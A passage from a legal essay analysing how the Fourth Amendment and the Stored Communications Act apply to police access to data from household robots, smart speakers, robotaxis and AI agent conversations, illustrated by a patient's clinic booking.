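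*Naperville* is still an imperfect precedent for the robot's owner, because the residents could not refuse a smart meter, whereas nobody has to buy a robot vacuum cleaner. The Seventh Circuit also distinguished *McIntyre* because police in that case got readings that a utility had already collected, and police would get a robot's data from its company in the same way. But *McIntyre* predates *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, and its monthly readings revealed far less than a robot's log would.

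Robots also raise a question about *Kyllo*'s exception for technology in general public use. In *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, Kerr (2018) noted that the *Naperville* ruling holds at least until smart meters are in general public use. Robot vacuum cleaners may already have reached that point. But it would be odd for the owner to lose on this ground, because owning a Roomba does not let people see the map of someone else's bedroom, whereas any passer-by with a thermal imager could have scanned Kyllo's house.

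After *Chatrie*, the resident probably has the better argument, although a court could decline to extend that decision from phones to household appliances. The resident's case is weakest for a bare floor plan, which an estate agent may once have published, and much stronger for a log of activity in the home.

*So fresh, so clean* (2024), a forensic study of the Roomba, describes how much such a log can contain. The researchers found undocumented interfaces in the robot's cloud service and wrote a program that retrieves its complete cleaning history and navigation data without touching the machine. They tested the program on a simulated crime scene, where it detected changes in the surroundings connected with the crime. If someone moved a sofa between Monday's cleaning and Tuesday's, for example, the robot would have taken a different path. The patient's log for the morning of the clinic visit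 might show only that the robot started at nine and could not get into one bedroom. But if the patient always starts the robot when leaving, months of logs would show when the home was usually empty.

### Smart speakers and home cameras

Police have sought recordings from other household devices for years, but courts have rarely had to decide whether getting them is a search, because police have tended to obtain a warrant first. After a man was found dead in James Bates's hot tub in Arkansas, police served a warrant on Amazon for recordings from Bates's Echo, a smart speaker. Amazon objected, CriminalDefenseLawyer reported, but the court never ruled on the objection because Bates agreed to release the recordings. Police also relied on his water meter, which they said showed "excessive" use, according to Criminal Legal News. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2018, a New Hampshire judge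 found probable cause to think that Echo recordings from a house where two women had been killed contained evidence, and ordered Amazon to produce them.

A warrant does not always keep a request narrow. Politico reported in 2023 that police in Hamilton, Ohio, got a warrant for footage from all of a man's Ring cameras, including some inside his house, while investigating his neighbour. A doorbell camera mostly films callers and passers-by in public view, so its footage raises the same questions as a robotaxi's street video. An indoor camera records the inside of the home, which *Kyllo* was meant to protect, and a robot can carry a camera into every room.

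### When an employee can see through the robot

Strangers have already seen images of the inside of people's homes taken by household robots. According to Gadget Review's *Roomba Privacy Scandal*, Roomba cameras took intimate pictures in 2020, including one of a person on the toilet, and workers at the data-labelling company Scale AI saw them. MIT Technology Review revealed in December 2022 that contract workers had posted some of the images in online groups, including on Facebook. iRobot said that the pictures came from modified test robots that were not on sale, and that the users had agreed in writing to send it data, though that agreement is unlikely to have covered posting the images online.

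A person may be watching live through a humanoid robot. 1X's NEO was on sale for $20,000 in October 2026 and still relied on remote operators, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Owners can set no-go zones, the company can blur people in the operator's view, and rings on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is active, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports that 1X also trains its robots on data from household tasks, although the company says in its published answers to customers that owners can opt out.

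Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), customers who pre-order a robot see the terms of sale only when the company invites them to complete the purchase. Before then, they accept a privacy policy that lets 1X give personal information to law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate to comply with "lawful requests and legal process". That wording does not commit 1X to insisting on a warrant.

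Some people hire a humanoid robot rather than buy one. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, charges $30 to send a robot to clean a flat. According to Antipov (2026), in *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*, a person operates the robot remotely, the company uses the visit to train its AI, and the customer cannot switch off the cameras during cleaning.

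The government would argue that these customers have given up their privacy more clearly than Chatrie did. In *Miller*, the Court stressed that bank employees saw the customer's papers, and a NEO owner wants the operator to see the kitchen in order to load the dishwasher. The operator is also free to tell police what was on the worktop, as a cleaner would be.

But people have always let workers into their homes without inviting the police. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let officers into a guest's room. The Supreme Court held that the search was unlawful, even though a hotel guest accepts that maids and repairmen will come in. A remote operator's visit is quite similar because it has a set length and purpose. Using the data for training should not by itself defeat the privacy claim either, since Google used Location History to improve its apps and the Court still protected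 it.

Two Ninth Circuit rulings suggest which footage from a home robot the Fourth Amendment might protect. In *United States v. Wahchumwah* (2013), a man invited an undercover agent into his home, and the agent secretly filmed him. The court held that this was not a search, because the camera recorded only what the guest could see. In *United States v. Nerber* (2000), police hid a camera in a hotel room where informants were meeting suspects. The court held that the suspects could expect not to be filmed once the informants had left. On that reasoning, a NEO owner would have a fairly weak privacy claim over footage from a session they had booked with an operator, and a much stronger one over anything the robot recorded when they thought nobody was watching.

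TechRadar also quotes a Reddit user who imagined police ordering an operator to walk the robot around an empty house and look through the drawers. That would be a new search of the home, which a warrant for stored footage would not authorise. *Jardines* would apply more directly, because police would be using the robot's permission to be there for a purpose the owner never agreed to. Even if police had a warrant for the house, it is uncertain whether a judge could make a company do this. In 2003, the Ninth Circuit refused to let the FBI eavesdrop through a car's built-in emergency system, but only because the listening disabled the service for the customer.

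### Guests, children, workers and housemates

A home robot can record guests as well as its owner. A guest's privacy rights depend largely on the kind of visit. In *Minnesota v. Olson* (1990), the Supreme Court held that an overnight guest can expect privacy in the host's home. In *Minnesota v. Carter* (1998), it held that two men who spent a few hours in a flat bagging cocaine could not, although five justices would have protected most social guests. A friend who comes to dinner therefore has a decent claim against a police demand for the robot's video. Like a bystander on the street, the friend has no agreement with the company. But the host could give police the recording, just as the host could tell them what the friend said.

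A live-in nanny can expect privacy in their own room. A cleaner who comes for two hours a week has a weaker claim to privacy but may still have one, because people can have some privacy from the government at work. In *Mancusi v. DeForte* (1968), the Court let a union official challenge state officials' seizure of papers from an office he shared with colleagues. Children also have privacy rights at home, but in practice a parent usually decides whether police see the footage.

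Someone who shares a place can also consent to a search that affects an absent housemate. The Supreme Court held this in *United States v. Matlock* (1974), where police arrested William Matlock in the front yard of the house where he lived and a woman who shared his bedroom let them search the room. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a wife invited police in to look for evidence of her husband's drug use, but he was at the door and refused. The Court held that the search was unreasonable as to him. It acknowledged that it was drawing a fine line, because police can still rely on one housemate's consent when the other is asleep in the next room and is never asked.

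Like the sleeping housemate, nearly everyone misses the chance to object when police want robot data. A patient who is at the clinic cannot object when their partner opens the app and shows an officer the video. The patient's best protection may be a separate password. In *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), the Fourth Circuit held that a woman who shared a computer with a man could not consent to a search of his password-protected files. Similarly, a partner who can start the robot but has never had the login to the cloud account should not be able to consent to a search of that account.

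### What Calo and Kaminski expected

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, anticipated much of this in *Robots and Privacy*, an essay from the early 2010s. He warned that a connected household robot would give governments, litigants and hackers a new way to see inside homes. He also thought people would respond to robots as if they were alive, and that their treatment of the robots would leave unusually personal records.

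Margot Kaminski, now a law professor at the University of Colorado, predicted in *Robots in the Home: What Will We Have Agreed To?* (2015) that household robots would expose contradictions in American privacy law. That seems right, because *Kyllo* supports requiring a warrant for a robot's map of a home's interior, while *Miller* supports letting the government obtain the same map from the company without one. In *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), she and three roboticists proposed protecting privacy partly through design, and argued that a robot's appearance should not mislead people about what it senses. For example, a robot that closes its eyes should not keep filming through another camera. NEO's coloured rings and blurring are steps in that direction, but Tau's customers cannot turn the cameras off.

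No court seems to have decided yet whether police need a warrant for a household robot's data. Experts told CBS News for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that wider adoption of humanoids was still years away, so a decision may take a while if it depends on a case involving one. Calo's point about personal records has already come true, but mostly through software that people talk to rather than robots.

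## Conversations, files and action logs of AI agents

A patient who asks an AI agent to book an appointment only has to give it a date and the name of the clinic. But people often tell an AI system more than it needs, so the patient may also describe the symptoms, ask whether they are serious and mention who must not find out. If police ask the AI company for that conversation, a court has to decide what typing it legally amounts to. Lawyers can compare it to storing a private paper, doing business with a company, confiding in a friend or instructing an assistant. The comparison matters because courts have protected people much better in some of these situations than in others.

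According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal court appeared to have decided by May 2026 whether people can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories. None seems to have done so since *Chatrie*. One reason is that police tend to get a warrant, so courts don't have to decide whether they needed one. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, notes that OpenAI gives investigators the content of conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that also mentions subpoenas, but the FBI still got a warrant for a suspect's Grok prompts.

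### Storing private papers

In a fraud investigation of Steven Warshak, who owned a supplement company in Ohio, federal agents asked his email provider, NuVox, to keep copies of his future messages without telling him. They then obtained about 27,000 emails with a subpoena and a court order, neither of which required probable cause.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that government agents had needed a warrant to get Warshak's emails from his provider, NuVox, because people can expect privacy in emails that a company stores or sends for them. The court compared NuVox to the post office and the phone company. NuVox could look at emails in some circumstances, but this did not remove the expectation of privacy, because phone companies could also listen to calls when the Supreme Court protected those calls in *Katz*. The court still allowed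 the emails as evidence because the agents had relied in good faith on a federal statute.

Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) write in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that a prompt is content "in exactly the sense Warshak protected". They warn lawyers to combine *Warshak* with the reasoning in *Chatrie* rather than rely on *Chatrie* alone, since it was about location. That is good advice, because Justice Kagan's remarks in *Chatrie* about emails, documents and calendars were not binding but describe much of what an agent handles. The patient's calendar entries are no less private after the agent checks them and a second company has a copy.

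The comparison is weaker for the conversation itself. The Sixth Circuit distinguished *Miller* partly because NuVox only carried Warshak's emails to other people, whereas Miller's bank was meant to receive his deposit slips and use them. The patient's request went only to the AI company. The government can therefore argue that the patient lost any Fourth Amendment claim to it once the company received it, as people ordinarily do with a letter once it reaches the person they sent it to. The patient's best answer is that Google was also the only company to receive Chatrie's Location History, and the Court still treated it as his.

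Under *Warshak*, a provider might also defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit and monitor their emails. AI companies check conversations for misuse. OpenAI, for example, banned an account for violent content in June 2025 (Kyla Lee, *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, 2026). But the federal appeals court covering New York, the Second Circuit, ruled in 2024 that Google's terms about what it may review did not remove a user's expectation of privacy in his emails "as against the government". *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) argues that courts should treat AI tools like other software in this respect.

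### Doing business with a company

The government would prefer to compare the AI company to Miller's bank, because the company acts on the patient's request as well as storing it, and may use the conversation to improve its products. A prosecutor could also quote OpenAI's own legal argument against any ChatGPT user. In a privacy lawsuit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to a policy under which it may disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

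The government can also cite *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), from the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. Police investigating an assault obtained a warrant for Google's records of anyone who had searched for the victim's name or address in the week before the attack. The results led them to Kurtz's internet connection, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Overview of Commonwealth v. Kurtz*. According to the lead opinion, Kurtz had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the searches, because using the internet is voluntary in a way that carrying a phone is not. Google had also told users that it would collect and store their searches. The opinion treats that notice as enough to defeat the privacy claim, in a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *No Privacy Interest in Internet Searches*.

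*Kurtz* is a weaker precedent than it sounds. Todd (2025), in *Concurring Opinion*, agreed only with the result, and the lead opinion's reasoning did not have a majority. The lead opinion was also limited to "unprotected" searches, and Justice Donohue wrote a heated dissent, according to For The Defense's *Searching Can Get You Searched* (2026). Six months later, in *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a very similar distinction between carrying a phone and choosing to use a service on it. Colorado's supreme court had already recognised a privacy interest in search history under its state constitution.

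The government has a better argument based on *Chatrie*, where Kagan stressed that phone users do not want a company to see or use their location. The patient, by contrast, did want the AI company's system to use the prompt, since it could not have booked anything otherwise. But Kagan's examples of private material included emails and calendar entries, which people also want Google's systems to use to deliver messages and send reminders. Wanting a computer to carry out a request is different from wanting the company's staff to know about it.

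*Miller* fits the AI company's billing records much better than it fits the conversation. The action log, which lists what the agent did and when, is harder to classify. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that police did not conduct a search by collecting the addresses of a suspect's emails and the numerical addresses of the websites he visited. The court compared this data to the dialled numbers in *Smith*, but noted that full web addresses might be different because they can show which pages someone read. A log entry that records only a connection to a clinic's website at 8.04 resembles the data in *Forrester*, while one that records what the agent typed into the clinic's form is much closer to the conversation.

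### Confiding in someone who may tell

While Teamsters union president Jimmy Hoffa was on trial in Nashville in 1962, Edward Partin, a union official from Louisiana, spent time in his hotel suite and told a federal agent that Hoffa was trying to bribe jurors. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect Hoffa from his mistake in trusting Partin. The government also won *United States v. White* (1971), in which an informant wore a hidden radio transmitter so that agents could hear a suspect talk to him about drugs. Four justices thought that if the informant could repeat the conversation afterwards, he could also transmit it while it was happening.

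Many people talk to a chatbot much as they would to a friend, so the government can argue that they take the same risk that the listener will repeat what they say. In his *Chatrie* dissent, Justice Alito listed *White* among the decisions that limit *Katz*, and the majority did not disturb it.

But Partin and the informant in *White* had agreed to help the government. An AI company that gets a demand from police usually hasn't, unless the company itself reported the conversation. The person Katz called could also have told the FBI everything, and the FBI still needed a warrant to listen without that person's agreement. The government can reply that a grand jury could have forced that person to testify, and Katz could not have objected on Fourth Amendment grounds. The comparison therefore depends on whether the AI company is like the person Katz called or the phone company that carried the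 call.

### Whether telling software is telling anyone

In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, Tokson (2011) argued that giving information to an automated system is not the same as disclosing it to a person. Internet companies receive nearly everything their users do online, but their equipment usually processes it without any employee looking at it. Courts had begun to treat such equipment as equivalent to a human listener without discussing why.

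The main obstacle is *Smith*, where the majority treated automatic switching equipment as the modern counterpart of a telephone operator. By that reasoning, an AI agent is the modern counterpart of a secretary, who would have heard the whole request. But *Smith* was about dialled numbers, and courts have not extended that reasoning to everything a computer handles. Email companies' software scans messages for spam, so hardly any email would be private if automatic processing counted as disclosure. The Sixth Circuit protected Warshak's emails despite such scanning.

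Tokson's argument is harder to make when employees read some conversations. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* reports that Google warns people who use its chatbot not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The article argues that consumer chatbots probably get less protection than email. A user who has read Google's warning cannot easily claim that only a machine would see the conversation. Even so, the user does not know whether a reviewer will ever see it, and a reviewer who checks a sample for quality is not working for the police. The hotel guest in *Stoner* likewise kept his right to privacy even though he expected maids to enter his room.

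Companies also use conversations to train their models. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney in Texas, has said police could argue that users therefore have no privacy interest in their chats, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). As with video from home robots, the argument is not very convincing if training only adjusts a model's parameters, since Google also used Location History to improve its products. It would be stronger if a model could repeat a user's words to strangers. Curl and Kshirsagar consider it an open question whether a document counts as disclosed when a model memorises it, at least for legal privilege.

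Some agents also save notes about the user for later conversations. This does little to weaken Tokson's argument, because saving a note does not show it to an employee. The notes also make the record more revealing, which should strengthen the user's claim under *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. Pfefferkorn observes that a model that can remember more is more useful to the user and leaves the company with a fuller log. The government could compare the notes to a bank's ledger, since the company's software wrote them. That comparison would be weaker if the user could read, correct and delete the notes, as Chatrie could with his Location History.

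In one respect, AI has made Tokson's distinction harder to rely on than it was in 2011. A company's servers could then hold a million emails without anyone knowing what was in them. Now an employee could ask an AI to summarize the patient's medical worries without reading any of the conversations. The patient's privacy therefore depends less on whether anyone has read the text and more on what the company lets its staff ask.

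### Instructing an assistant

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another person's behalf, such as an estate agent selling a house. The agent owes that person loyalty and generally may not use their confidential information for other purposes. If an AI company owed its users the same duties, the patient could more reasonably expect it to keep the conversation private. Justice Gorsuch's reasoning in *Chatrie* would also help the patient, because the patient would have entrusted the information to the company for a limited purpose, like a driver who gives a valet the car keys.

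This is probably how most patients would describe what they were doing. But no general rule makes an AI company its users' agent in this sense, and a duty of confidence does not necessarily create a Fourth Amendment right. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court did not let a restaurant owner block the tax authorities' demand for business records she had given her accountant. It reasoned that she could expect little privacy in records handed over to prepare tax returns, since much of the information had to go to the government anyway. A patient could distinguish *Couch* on that ground, because people don't book clinic appointments in order to report them to the government.

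Treating the agent as an assistant can also hurt the user, because the law usually attributes an assistant's authorised acts to the person who gave the instructions. If the clinic's form asks for the reason for the visit and the agent fills it in from an old email, the government would say that the patient disclosed the reason to the clinic. That seems fair if the patient saw and approved the completed form, but much less fair if the patient approved only the appointment time. Miller knew what he was giving his bank, while this patient did not know that the agent was revealing anything.

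### Two disputes in Manhattan

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned that prosecutors were investigating him and used Anthropic's Claude to work on his defence, though his lawyers had not asked him to. Prosecutors later charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and FBI agents searching his home with a warrant seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the documents. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner had not used it to get legal advice from one. Judge Rakoff also considered the conversations not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on what users typed and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators.

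Prosecutors ordinarily cannot use a privileged conversation with a lawyer, even if they got it with a valid warrant. The Fourth Amendment is a separate protection that limits how the government obtains information, whether or not it is privileged. A letter to a friend in someone's desk is not privileged, but police still need a warrant to enter the house and take it. Heppner's lawyers did not challenge the warrant for his home, so Rakoff did not have to decide whether the government could have got the conversations from Anthropic without a warrant.

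Prosecutors will still quote the passage in which Rakoff denied that Heppner had any reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Another judge would be wrong to rely on it heavily in a Fourth Amendment case. Rakoff wrote before *Chatrie*, and his reliance on the privacy policy is hard to reconcile with the Second Circuit's 2024 ruling on Google's terms, which binds his court on that subject. Steptoe's *Public AI Use Not Privileged* also questions this part of the decision.

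Rakoff cited an order that described users as having voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. But that order, issued in copyright litigation against the company, concerned a sample of 20 million conversations from which OpenAI was to remove identifying details. The judge approved the sample's release after weighing users' privacy against the value of the evidence, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A detective's request for one named patient's conversations would be a much greater intrusion.

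In the other Manhattan dispute, prosecutors did demand records from an AI company. They had charged Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, with defrauding the company's investors, and obtained a warrant for his ChatGPT records. His lawyers objected that the demand was too broad and would expose privileged discussions with them. On 15 June 2026, Judge Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had considered the objection, according to Matthew Russell Lee (2026), in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege*.

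Schofield then refused to cancel the warrant. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that she did not decide whether it would cover privileged material, and left Kim free to claim privilege over particular items later. *United States v. Kim* is therefore little help in determining whether prosecutors needed the warrant.

Other judges have protected some conversations as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes two rulings. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations of a woman representing herself. In June 2026, a New York state judge blocked a civil subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records. These rulings would not help the patient, who was booking an appointment and had no lawsuit in mind.

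In a more recent ruling, made by early December 2026, a US federal judge refused to let OpenAI keep under seal the ChatGPT conversations of the person who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The ruling came in civil lawsuits accusing OpenAI of negligence, and it decided whether the public could see documents in the case. Kyla Lee infers that people cannot claim much privacy in such records in criminal cases either, but that goes too far, because the judge did not decide what police must do to obtain them.

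### The copies left by one booking

If the patient's instruction also told the agent to pay a deposit and order the robotaxi, that single sentence would leave records with several companies. The table shows roughly how well the Fourth Amendment protects each copy. Statutes may add protection, or apply where the Constitution does not.

| Copy | Holder | Likely constitutional protection | What it shows |
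|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Calendar provider | Strong, given *Warshak* and Kagan's remarks in *Chatrie* | Time and place |
| Prompt and reply | AI company | Fairly strong, if a court treats them like email | The reason for the visit, in the patient's words |
| Stored memory | AI company | Fairly strong, especially if the patient can edit it | Health details from earlier conversations |
| Screenshots | AI company | Fairly strong for private pages | Whatever was on the page, including details the patient never typed |
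| Action log | AI company | Uncertain, and weaker for bare times and addresses | Which sites the agent used, and when |
| Appointment | Clinic | Uncertain | The booking and perhaps the reason for it |
| Trip log | Robotaxi company | Disputed | Arrival at the clinic |
| Card payment | Card company | Weak under *Miller* | The clinic's name, the date and the amount |

The clinic's record has uncertain protection because the Supreme Court has said relatively little about medical records. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police. The Court held that this was an unreasonable search if the women had not consented, and observed that patients normally expect such results to stay with medical staff. A private clinic's appointment book is less sensitive than a drug test, and lower courts have disagreed about whether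 patients can expect privacy even in prescription records.

The card statement has the weakest protection, and it can lead investigators to most of the other copies. It may show a deposit to the clinic, a payment to the robotaxi company on the day of the appointment and a monthly subscription to the AI company. An investigator who subpoenaed the statement would know whom to ask next and which dates to ask about. If there were other evidence of a crime, the payments could also help establish probable cause for a warrant to read the patient's conversation, which is the best-protected record.

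However, the card statement doesn't usually show why the patient went. A clinic may treat many conditions, and only the conversation, the stored memory and perhaps the clinic's own record would show which one prompted the visit. Requiring a warrant for the conversation is therefore still useful, even though it cannot keep the visit secret.

Involving more companies may also weaken the claim to privacy in the conversation. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's account of a 2026 conference panel, reports that the speakers favoured a warrant requirement for chats but worried about agents that use other agents or outside plug-ins. A court might think that a user cannot expect privacy in data that so many companies can reach. That would be a poor reason to deny protection if the patient did not choose those companies or know about them.

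A different difficulty arises when a person relies on one company for many services. Alito pointed out in *Chatrie* that a company such as Google may provide someone's phone plan, location services, payments and shopping, and has reasons to combine the data. If the same company also ran the patient's agent, one demand could cover both the prompt and the payment. A judge who applied *Warshak* to the prompt and *Miller* to the payment would have to separate records that the company might keep in the same account history.

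### Agents that run on the user's device

An agent can also run on the patient's own phone or laptop. If the prompts, memory and screenshots never leave the device, the AI company has no copies to hand over, and the government cannot rely on the third-party doctrine to get them. Police would have to search the device itself, and *Riley* generally requires a warrant for that, even after an arrest. They also could not search every user's conversations through one company, just as they apparently can no longer search Location History through Google.

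The protection can fail if the device backs up its conversations to a server or sends difficult requests to a larger model there, because the company may then have a copy. Police can also ask the owner for permission to search. According to TechSpot, Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told *The Washington Post* that most people agree when officers ask to look through their phones, though they usually have the right to refuse. An owner who agrees may give police the whole history, without the limits a judge could have set in a warrant.

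Running the agent at home would also not prevent it from leaving records elsewhere. The clinic would still need a name for the appointment, the robotaxi company would need an address, and the card company would record both payments. A local agent would keep this patient's symptoms and worries off the AI company's servers, but an investigator with the card statement could still find out about the visit.

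## What federal and state statutes require

The Constitution sets only a minimum, and legislatures have sometimes required more. Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, the year after *Katz*, and the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978, two years after *Miller*. Under the 1978 statute, most federal agencies must notify a bank's customer before they get the customer's records, so the customer can object. The statute does not cover grand jury subpoenas or state police. Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, after *Miller* and *Smith* (Pfefferkorn, 2026, *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*).

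Whether these statutes protect a record usually depends on what kind of company holds it, not on how revealing it is. Federal health privacy rules, for example, apply to a clinic but not to the robotaxi company that drove the patient there. The rules still allow the clinic to give police its records in response to a grand jury subpoena.

### Which companies the Stored Communications Act covers

The main federal statute on stored data is the Stored Communications Act (SCA), part of the 1986 Act. It limits when a company may disclose customers' data and sets out what the government needs to compel disclosure. It covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send or receive messages, as email and phone companies do. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network, as cloud storage companies do. Many companies now provide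 both.

The Act does not apply to records held by someone who took part in the communication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*. If a patient emails a clinic, the Act protects the copy on the email company's server but not the copy in the clinic's own files.

For data the Act does cover, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (section 2703) sets different requirements for content and non-content data.

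| Data | Least the government needs under section 2703 |
|---|---|
| Content that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less | Warrant |
| Content stored for longer, or held by a remote computing service | Subpoena or section 2703(d) order with notice to the customer, or a warrant without notice |
| Other customer records, such as logs of whom someone contacted | Section 2703(d) order |
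| Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |

To get a section 2703(d) order, as investigators did in *Carpenter*, the government must offer specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the data is relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A subpoena is enough to get basic subscriber information, which includes a customer's name, address, internet address, means of payment and the times and lengths of sessions. A detective with a subpoena could learn that the patient used the agent for ten minutes on the morning of the booking, but not what the patient asked it.

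The 180-day rule made some sense in 1986, when people downloaded their email and providers did not usually keep it for long, but it makes very little sense now. McCutcheon (2024) argues that the rule is impractical at best and unconstitutional at worst after *Carpenter*. Since *Warshak*, large providers have generally insisted on a warrant for content of any age, but Congress has not changed the rule. A Senate bill to update the Act went to committee in June 2026.

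The government can also make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it renews the request. It can do this without a judge's approval, though it needs that approval to obtain the records afterwards. If the patient deletes a conversation the day after such a request, the company must still keep its copy.

A defendant cannot have evidence excluded just because the government broke the SCA, as Perkins Coie notes. The defendant usually has to show that the government also violated the Fourth Amendment. The customer may be able to sue for damages, but a provider has a defence if it relied in good faith on a warrant or court order.

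### Emergencies and other permitted disclosures

Section 2702 of the U.S. Code (2018) bars providers that serve the public from disclosing content to anyone, or other customer records to a government, unless an exception applies. A provider may disclose data with the customer's consent, for example, or when disclosure is necessary to protect its own rights or property. It may also give police content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.

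The emergency exception lets a company disclose data to a government without a court order. The company must believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If a patient told an AI agent about a plan to take an overdose that evening, the agent's operator could probably alert the authorities. The exception would not cover a request to book an appointment for an embarrassing illness.

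The exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so the company can refuse and tell police to get a warrant. For customer records, the Act once required a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger, but Congress relaxed this in 2006. Some flexibility is sensible because a company may have only minutes to decide whether a threat is real. The company also has to judge whether the request really came from police. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who forged emergency requests from police.

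Each year, the attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received data from under the emergency exception. Local police departments do not have to report their own figures.

### Whether the Act covers an AI agent

No court seems to have directly decided whether an AI company is covered. Pfefferkorn argues that it is. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data people exchange with websites as electronic communications, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and text entered in online forms as content. A prompt is very similar, and the reply reveals what the prompt was about.

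In a March 2026 paper that Pfefferkorn quotes, Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell reach the same conclusion, arguing that information can be an electronic communication "even if there is no second party or communicant" because Congress also meant to protect people who upload data for a computer to store or process. On this view, an AI company is at least a remote computing service. An agent that can send the patient's emails could also reasonably be considered a communication service, at least for those emails.

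Federal investigators have proceeded as if the Act applies. A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited section 2703 in a warrant application for ChatGPT records from OpenAI. The agent did not specify which kind of provider OpenAI was, and Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just copied the wording from an earlier application.

The best argument against coverage is that the AI company is a party to the conversation, not a carrier or a storage company. The patient asked the company's system for something and got an answer, as a customer does when ordering from a shop's website. But a cloud spreadsheet also responds to what its user types, and it is a fairly clear example of remote processing. The agent is more like the spreadsheet than the shop because processing the user's information is the service itself.

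The Act's protection can also depend on what the company does with the conversation afterwards. The Act covers content held by a remote computing service if the company keeps it "solely" to provide storage or processing to the customer and is not authorised to access it to provide other services. In 2024, the California Court of Appeal relied partly on this condition in a murder case. Adrian Pina, charged with killing his brother Samuel, wanted two years of Samuel's messages from Snap and Meta for his defence. The companies said the Act forbade disclosure. The court held that the companies fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes.

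If that ruling is right, many AI companies would fall outside the Act too, since they check conversations for misuse and may train models on them. In *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, Pell and Salgado (2024) object that nearly everything a business does has a profit motive, and that Congress knew businesses would provide these services. They also argue that scanning files for malware or illegal images is a kind of processing.

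They are persuasive about security scans, which help provide the service the customer signed up for. Training is harder to defend on that basis, because the company may use the patient's conversation to build a product for other people. A patient who has turned training off would therefore have a better claim under the Act than one who typed the same thing but left training on, which is a strange result.

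The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision in September 2024, and the parties had finished their written arguments by January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the lower court's opinion does not bind other courts in the meantime. Even if the California Supreme Court upholds the decision, the patient could still argue that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant.

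Coverage would not help users in every way. Pervaiz (2026) points out in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the same definitions also affect which companies the US government can order to assist with foreign intelligence surveillance under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

### Robotaxi companies and their video

A robotaxi company is much less likely to be covered. In the closest precedent, *In re JetBlue Airways Corp. Privacy Litigation* (2005), some passengers sued JetBlue after it gave passenger data to a contractor working on a military security study. A federal judge in New York held that JetBlue was neither a communication service nor a remote computing service, because it sold flights and only used computers, including its booking website, to sell them.

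A robotaxi company sells rides much as an airline sells flights. The patient could argue that the app stores past trips for the rider to look up, but airlines' websites do that too. The company keeps the trip log and the phone's position mainly to run its own business. A voice call to the company's support staff does not help the patient either, because the company is a party to the call.

Street video fits the SCA even less well. The company's car films the woman at the clinic door and sends the video to the company's server. She did not transmit anything, and the company is not storing the clip for her or any other customer. The SCA therefore does not prevent police from obtaining the clip with a subpoena, or the company from giving it to them without being asked.

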